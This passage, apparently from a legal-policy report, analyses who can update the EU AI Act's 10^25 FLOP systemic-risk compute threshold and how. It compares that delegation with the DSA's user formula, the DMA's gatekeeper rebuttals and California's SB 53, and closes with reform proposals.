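- In its published questions and answers, the European Commission explained that the threshold should continue "to single out the most advanced models", which is hard to square with dozens of models above it.

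The Commission could reply that it had reviewed the evidence and still considered 10^25 a useful first filter. It might add that better algorithms could justify a lower figure. Courts overturn such judgements only for an obvious error, and experts disagree widely, so the government would probably lose.

The Swedish case would help with a narrower point. If a court accepted that an update was necessary, the Commission could not defend itself by saying it needed another study or, presumably, by pleading a lack of staff. Its position would also be weaker if it gave no answer. A formal letter from France or Germany would therefore be useful even without a lawsuit, because it would give the Commission a strong reason to explain publicly why it thought the figure was still right. Neither government appears to have sent one.

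If a government sued the Commission for failing to update the threshold and won, the Commission would have to act, but the court would not choose between 10^26 and any other figure. The court also could not fine the Commission for being slow, because the treaty's penalties for ignoring a judgment apply to member states. After losing a case brought by Sweden, the Commission took until September 2017 to adopt the criteria for biocides, almost four years after the deadline and three years after the suit began. On that schedule, a government that sued in early 2027 would get a new threshold around 2030.

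Companies have less chance of forcing a change. The treaty lets them complain to the Court that an institution has failed to address an act to them, and the courts have extended this to acts that would concern them directly and individually. A general threshold for all providers is hard to fit into either category. A provider that thinks the 10^25 threshold is out of date would do better to argue that its own model shouldn't be classified as having systemic risk.

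Parliament and the Council could solve the problem more simply by putting a deadline into Article 51(3). They did this elsewhere in the Omnibus, where the new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 on how the high-risk rules overlap with existing product laws. If the Commission misses that deadline, a government could rely on the Swedish judgment almost word for word.

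The next opportunity may come from a broader review of the EU's digital laws, the second step of the Commission's simplification plans. The public consultation on the review closed on 11 March 2026, according to a briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). If the review leads to another amendment of the AI Act, Parliament and the Council could require the Commission to reassess the threshold every year and publish its reasons, even when it leaves the threshold unchanged.

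## Who answers for the threshold

If the 10^25 threshold covers the wrong models, several institutions share the responsibility. Parliament and the Council chose the figure. The Commission can change it, and must do so when the state of the art requires. The AI Office explains which operations count towards it. The arrangement is accountable if the public can see who made a decision and someone can demand reasons, reverse the decision or remove the people who made it.

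### The case for the arrangement

Elected politicians made the main choices when they picked training compute as the trigger, set its level and defined the purpose for which the Commission may revise it. If the Commission changes the figure, Parliament or the Council can block the change during the scrutiny period, and either can withdraw the Commission's power to make such changes.

Parliament can also influence the Commission itself. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) lists written and oral questions and the hearings of would-be commissioners among Parliament's means of influence. Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, provided that this is also a majority of all members. It is very unlikely to do so over a compute threshold, but commissioners do have to answer its questions.

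*Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking* (Kaeding, 2017) explains how a veto can influence the Commission even if nobody uses it. The Commission wants to avoid public conflict with Parliament, so it anticipates objections and makes concessions while it can still change a draft. On this account, the Commission would consult Parliament's leading members on AI before adopting a threshold of 10^26, and might drop the plan if they opposed it.

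Kaeding's data only count vetoes, so they can't show how often concessions happen. A low number of vetoes could also mean that few members read the acts. He also mentions that one reason legislators delegate is to avoid direct responsibility for hard choices. In this case, the legislators made the first hard choice themselves and left the later ones to the Commission.

### A veto that rarely succeeds

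An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. Critics can point to the July 2022 vote on the EU taxonomy, the official list of economic activities that count as environmentally sustainable. The Commission had adopted a delegated act that added some gas and nuclear projects under certain conditions, and opponents in Parliament tried to block it.

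According to the European Parliament's press release *Taxonomy*, 278 members voted for the objection, 328 voted against it and 33 abstained. The objection needed an absolute majority of 353 votes, and it would also have failed under a simple majority.

The higher bar still made the campaign much harder. The objection would have had a simple majority if 26 members had switched sides, but it needed 75 more votes to reach the required 353.

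The vote was also yes-or-no, so a member who accepted nuclear power as sustainable but not gas had to accept both or reject both. The same could happen with the threshold. If the Commission put a rise to 10^26 and a new capability index into one act, members who wanted the index but not the higher figure could not separate the two. They could reject the act and say what they would accept, but the Commission would have to adopt a new one, and the scrutiny period would start again.

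Parliament and the Council rarely block delegated acts. Kaeding counted 545 delegated acts between December 2009 and April 2017, of which Parliament blocked six and the Council two. Another 27 attempts in Parliament failed, 11 in the full chamber and 16 in committee. By mid-2024 Parliament had received about 1,700 delegated acts and objected to 16, or less than 1%.

Kaeding attributes the rarity of vetoes to the effort of organising an objection. The acts are technical, the deadline is short, and members gain little from building a majority. But Parliament has sometimes used its veto on technical questions, including a definition of engineered nanomaterials and rules on cadmium in lighting. A new AI threshold would probably get more attention than most acts, because large governments, AI companies and safety groups already have positions on it.

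Governments that oppose a delegated act can still challenge it in court if the vote to block it fails. *European Parliament fails to vote down the Taxonomy*, a statement by the Greens/EFA group in Parliament, mentions that Austria and Luxembourg had announced a legal challenge to the taxonomy act. Austria did sue, and the General Court dismissed its case in September 2025.

### Nobody can veto inaction

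Parliament and the Council can object to a new threshold only after the Commission adopts a delegated act. If the Commission keeps the threshold at 10^25, the scrutiny period never starts. Revoking the Commission's power would make the threshold harder to change, because 10^25 would then stay in force until a new law replaced it.

Defenders of the arrangement can answer that inaction keeps the number that elected politicians chose. Parliament and the Council had the Act open for amendment as recently as July 2026 and did not change the figure. But they had agreed to a figure that the Commission would keep up to date, and the effect of a fixed number changes as developers train larger models. Officials said in 2023 that 10^25 was meant to capture the frontier models of the time, and it now also covers models well behind the frontier.

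Parliament can't write a new figure into the Act on its own either. With a few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws, so it decides whether to start either the quick procedure or the full one. Legislators can try to change the figure when the Commission proposes a law on a related subject, as it did with the Omnibus.

Parliament can, however, formally request a proposal, which the Commission may refuse. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the Commission has promised to reply within three months and to give detailed reasons for any refusal. If the Commission refused a request to amend Article 51, Parliament would therefore get a written explanation of why it still considered the threshold right.

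This objection has more evidence behind it than the others, because the Commission has left the power unused and has not explained why.

### Guidelines that change who is covered

Neither Parliament nor the Council can veto the guidelines that determine much of what the 10^25 FLOP threshold means in practice. While drafting them, the Commission raised its compute test for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. It would need a delegated act to raise the systemic-risk threshold by the same factor. The Commission also decided to leave the parent model's training compute out of a distilled model's total, which can keep a capable model out of the systemic-risk class.

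The Commission can reply that guidelines don't bind the courts, but this protects only against counting rules that are too strict. A provider can ignore such a rule and defend itself before a judge. If a rule is too lenient, the provider benefits and has no reason to sue, while a safety group that objects has no decision to challenge.

Guidelines are still useful because providers need answers to many small questions, and putting every answer through three to six months of scrutiny would be slow. The case for a veto is stronger for the few rules that can decide whether a model is covered, such as those on distillation, synthetic data and modified models.

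### One institution in several roles

The Commission can change the threshold, classify models, rule on rebuttals, investigate providers and fine them. The 2026 amendments widened its role. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online copy of the legislature's reasons, lists new enforcement powers for the AI Office among the main changes. An institution with all these roles could shape a rule to suit itself, for example by raising the threshold to reduce its caseload.

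EU competition law has long worked in a similar way. The Commission writes general exemptions, investigates and fines companies, and the courts review the results. A compute threshold is also hard to use against a particular company because it applies to every provider. The Commission can more easily single out a company when it designates a model or answers a rebuttal, but the company can challenge those decisions in court.

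Hacker and colleagues report a constitutional objection by the scholar Palumbo, who questions how much political discretion the vague concept of systemic risk grants, and to whom. Financial regulators of systemic risk have relatively explicit mandates and sets of indicators, and Palumbo worries that the AI Act has a weaker democratic basis.

That worry applies more to designation, which rests on a broad judgement, than to the threshold. The 10^25 figure leaves the Commission much less to decide once it has settled how to count compute. A more flexible test, such as a capability index that the Commission updates every six months, would catch more of the right models but also give officials more discretion.

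### Lobbying out of public view

France, Germany and industry groups have pressed for a higher threshold. Much of what outsiders know about the Commission's response comes from Bertuzzi's reports on MLex, a paid news service. The AI Board's minutes needn't record governments' positions, so French and German voters can't rely on them to find out what their ministers have requested.

Some of the lobbying is public. Bitkom and CCIA published their demands. Meyers and colleagues, who want the AI Office to reconsider compute thresholds, disclose that Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported or contributed to their project. Commission managers must also publish their meetings with lobbyists, but not their talks with national governments.

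Giving the decision back to Parliament and the Council wouldn't make it more transparent. They negotiated the Act behind closed doors, and the public knows the draft of 6 December 2023, which contained the 10^25 figure, from a leak. A delegated act is in some ways more open, since the Commission normally publishes the draft for comment. The Commission's secrecy matters more earlier, when it is deciding whether to draft an act and doesn't have to publish anything.

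### The Digital Services Act's formula

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU have stricter duties. The Commission can change that figure by delegated act, as it can change the AI Act's compute threshold, but the DSA gives it almost no choice about when or how.

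Under Article 33 of the DSA, the Commission must adjust the 45 million figure if the EU's population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level. It must then set the new figure at 10% of the population, rounded to the nearest million. The current figure is based on the 2020 population of about 447 million. It hasn't changed because the EU now has about 450 million people, and the Commission can't act unless the population rises above roughly 470 million or falls below 425 million.

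Tying the user threshold to population makes it very predictable and leaves lobbyists little to ask for, but the Commission can adjust it only for changes in population. If smaller platforms caused serious harm, the legislature would have to amend the law. That is tolerable for user numbers, because a tenth of the population means much the same in 2026 as it did in 2020. But training compute at the frontier has been growing about fivefold a year, so it would set off a 5% trigger about every 11 days.

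A formula also leaves open how to count. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions setting Meta's and TikTok's supervisory fees under the DSA. The fees depended on user numbers, and the Court held that the Commission should have set out its counting method in a delegated act. A provider disputing how the AI Office counts compute could cite this ruling, although the AI Act allows but does not require a delegated act on measuring compute.

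### The Digital Markets Act's rebuttal

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) has special rules for "gatekeepers", large companies that stand between other businesses and their customers. Mora's *TikTok Attempted to Circumvent the DMA by Claiming It Was Illegal* gives the main thresholds as more than 45 million active users and a market value above €75 billion. The law presumes that a company above the thresholds is a gatekeeper, but the company can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission may refine how it measures the thresholds, but only Parliament and the Council can change the figures.

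Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven*, a legal commentary, says the presumption lets the Commission designate companies quickly. Under the DMA, the Commission must also designate them within 45 working days of receiving complete information. The AI Act sets no deadline for answering a rebuttal.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was the first company to test the rebuttal in court. The Commission designated it in September 2023, and it sued two months later in case T-1077/23, *Bytedance v Commission*. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024), a press release on the judgment, nobody disputed that ByteDance met the thresholds. The company argued instead that they gave the wrong picture:

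- Its market value came mainly from China, and its EU turnover was low.
- It had no ecosystem of linked services, and many TikTok users also used rival networks.
- It was a challenger, and Meta and Alphabet had competed successfully by copying TikTok's main features.

The General Court dismissed the case in July 2024, eight months after ByteDance sued. The court pointed out that TikTok had quickly reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, and that its position had strengthened despite the imitators. The Commission had made some mistakes in assessing ByteDance's arguments, but they didn't change the result.

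The Court of Justice heard ByteDance's appeal on 12 May 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Hearing*). On 15 October Advocate General Biondi, whose advice doesn't bind the judges, proposed dismissing the appeal on the points the Court had asked him to address. The Court had not yet ruled.

Biondi's opinion matters for AI companies because the DMA and the AI Act both require "sufficiently substantiated" arguments. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi would require a "high degree of plausibility", which is more than raising doubts but less than near-certainty. If a company met that standard, the Commission would have to open an investigation before rejecting its arguments.

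Biondi also thinks a company must submit all its material with its notification. If the courts read the AI Act the same way, the rule would be harsh on providers that have to notify before training starts, whereas a DMA company notifies on the basis of past users and turnover.

Rebuttals can succeed under the DMA. In 2024 the Commission decided not to designate Microsoft's browser Edge although it met the thresholds. Opera, which makes a rival browser, sued and lost in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). The Browser Choice Alliance, a campaign group that wants Edge designated, describes the exemption as exceptional in its statement *EU court ruling preserves status quo*.

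Opera could bring its case because the Commission had made the decision public. A competitor might never learn that the Commission had accepted a rebuttal under the AI Act, since there is still no public list of systemic-risk models.

The DMA allows quick decisions in individual cases and leaves its thresholds to elected legislators. Those thresholds are hard to update, but they go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold. Rebuttals make up for a threshold that is wrong for a few companies, but they would be a slow remedy if it were wrong for dozens of AI models, because the Commission would have to consider each model separately.

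### California's yearly recommendation

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The compute threshold is written into the statute, and no state official can change it.

Instead, the state's Department of Technology must assess every year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. Among other things, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them. It sends its recommendations to the legislature, which decides whether to amend the law. The law set 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the first recommendations.

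California had considered a design closer to the EU's. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 deals better with inaction than the AI Act does, because the department has to take a position every year. If the legislature ignores a recommended new figure, voters can see which body is responsible. However, officials cannot change the figure themselves, so any change has to wait for the legislature. That may add little delay when legislators are willing, since SB 53 itself took less than nine months from introduction to signature, but it could add years when they are divided.

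The table compares the four designs:

| Law | Who can change the figure | Speed | Predictability | Political control | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The Commission, subject to a veto | 7 to 17 months once work starts | Low, because a change could come at any time and in either direction | A veto over changes but not over inaction | 10^25, unchanged since 2024 |
| DSA | The Commission, using a fixed formula | Automatic, but only for population changes | High | The legislature chose the formula | 45 million, unchanged |
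| DMA | Parliament and the Council | Slow for the figures, fast for designations | High for the figures, lower for rebuttals | Full control of the figures | ByteDance's appeal awaiting judgment after the October opinion |
| SB 53 | The state legislature | Depends on the legislature | High, with yearly notice of possible changes | Full control, with expert advice | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |

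EU courts have mostly sided with the Commission in DMA cases so far. On 8 July 2026 the General Court also upheld Apple's designation as a gatekeeper for its App Store and iOS, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Those cases suggest that a clear presumption holds up well in court, which is encouraging for the AI Act's design. They offer less evidence about what happens when the number behind the presumption is out of date.

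### Proposals to redesign the delegation

A fixed review date, as Bitkom and Erben et al. have proposed, is the simplest reform. Delegated acts take too long for the Commission to adopt two a year, but it could review the evidence twice a year and act only when it found a reason to. The California law usefully requires a report even when the conclusion is "no change". If Article 51(3) required a published assessment each year, a missed deadline would be a clear breach that a government could take to court.

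In 2010, members of the European Parliament suggested a stricter approach, according to Parltrack, a website that archives the Parliament's procedures. The legislature could limit a delegation in time and renew it only at the Commission's express request. Under the AI Act, the power renews automatically. If the Commission had to ask for renewal, it would have to defend its record on the threshold in 2029. But a refusal would leave the threshold fixed at 10^25, so the possibility of one would put little pressure on a Commission that isn't using the power anyway.

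Published criteria would address Palumbo's concern about the Commission's discretion. The Commission could issue guidelines, without a new law, stating what evidence would make an update "necessary", such as how far models just above 10^25 lag behind the best ones in tests. EU courts expect the Commission to give reasons when it departs from its own published rules, so judges could also test an update against the criteria. The criteria would help companies plan, though lobbyists would argue over them as well as the threshold.

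Automatic adjustment would remove the Commission's choice of when to act, as the DSA's formula does. Erben and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. That would rest on weaker data than the DSA's formula, which uses official population statistics, because nobody keeps an official count of training compute.

A single company could also move the threshold for everyone. If one developer trained a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 1.5 × 10^26, would drop below it. The legislature could reduce this problem by using the average of several developers' largest runs and capping the change in any one year. The AI Office would then have to verify the figures, since each developer's declaration would affect its competitors' duties.

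The most ambitious proposal would change the EU treaties. *Rethinking the Constitutional Architecture of EU Executive Rulemaking* recommends that national governments deliberate on the Commission's rules, as they did in the committees that existed before the Lisbon Treaty, with a veto for both Parliament and the Council. It also calls for public participation in rulemaking, which could make the arguments about the threshold public before the Commission settled on a draft. But every member state would have to ratify the change, and a stronger veto would not help if the Commission never proposed to amend the threshold.
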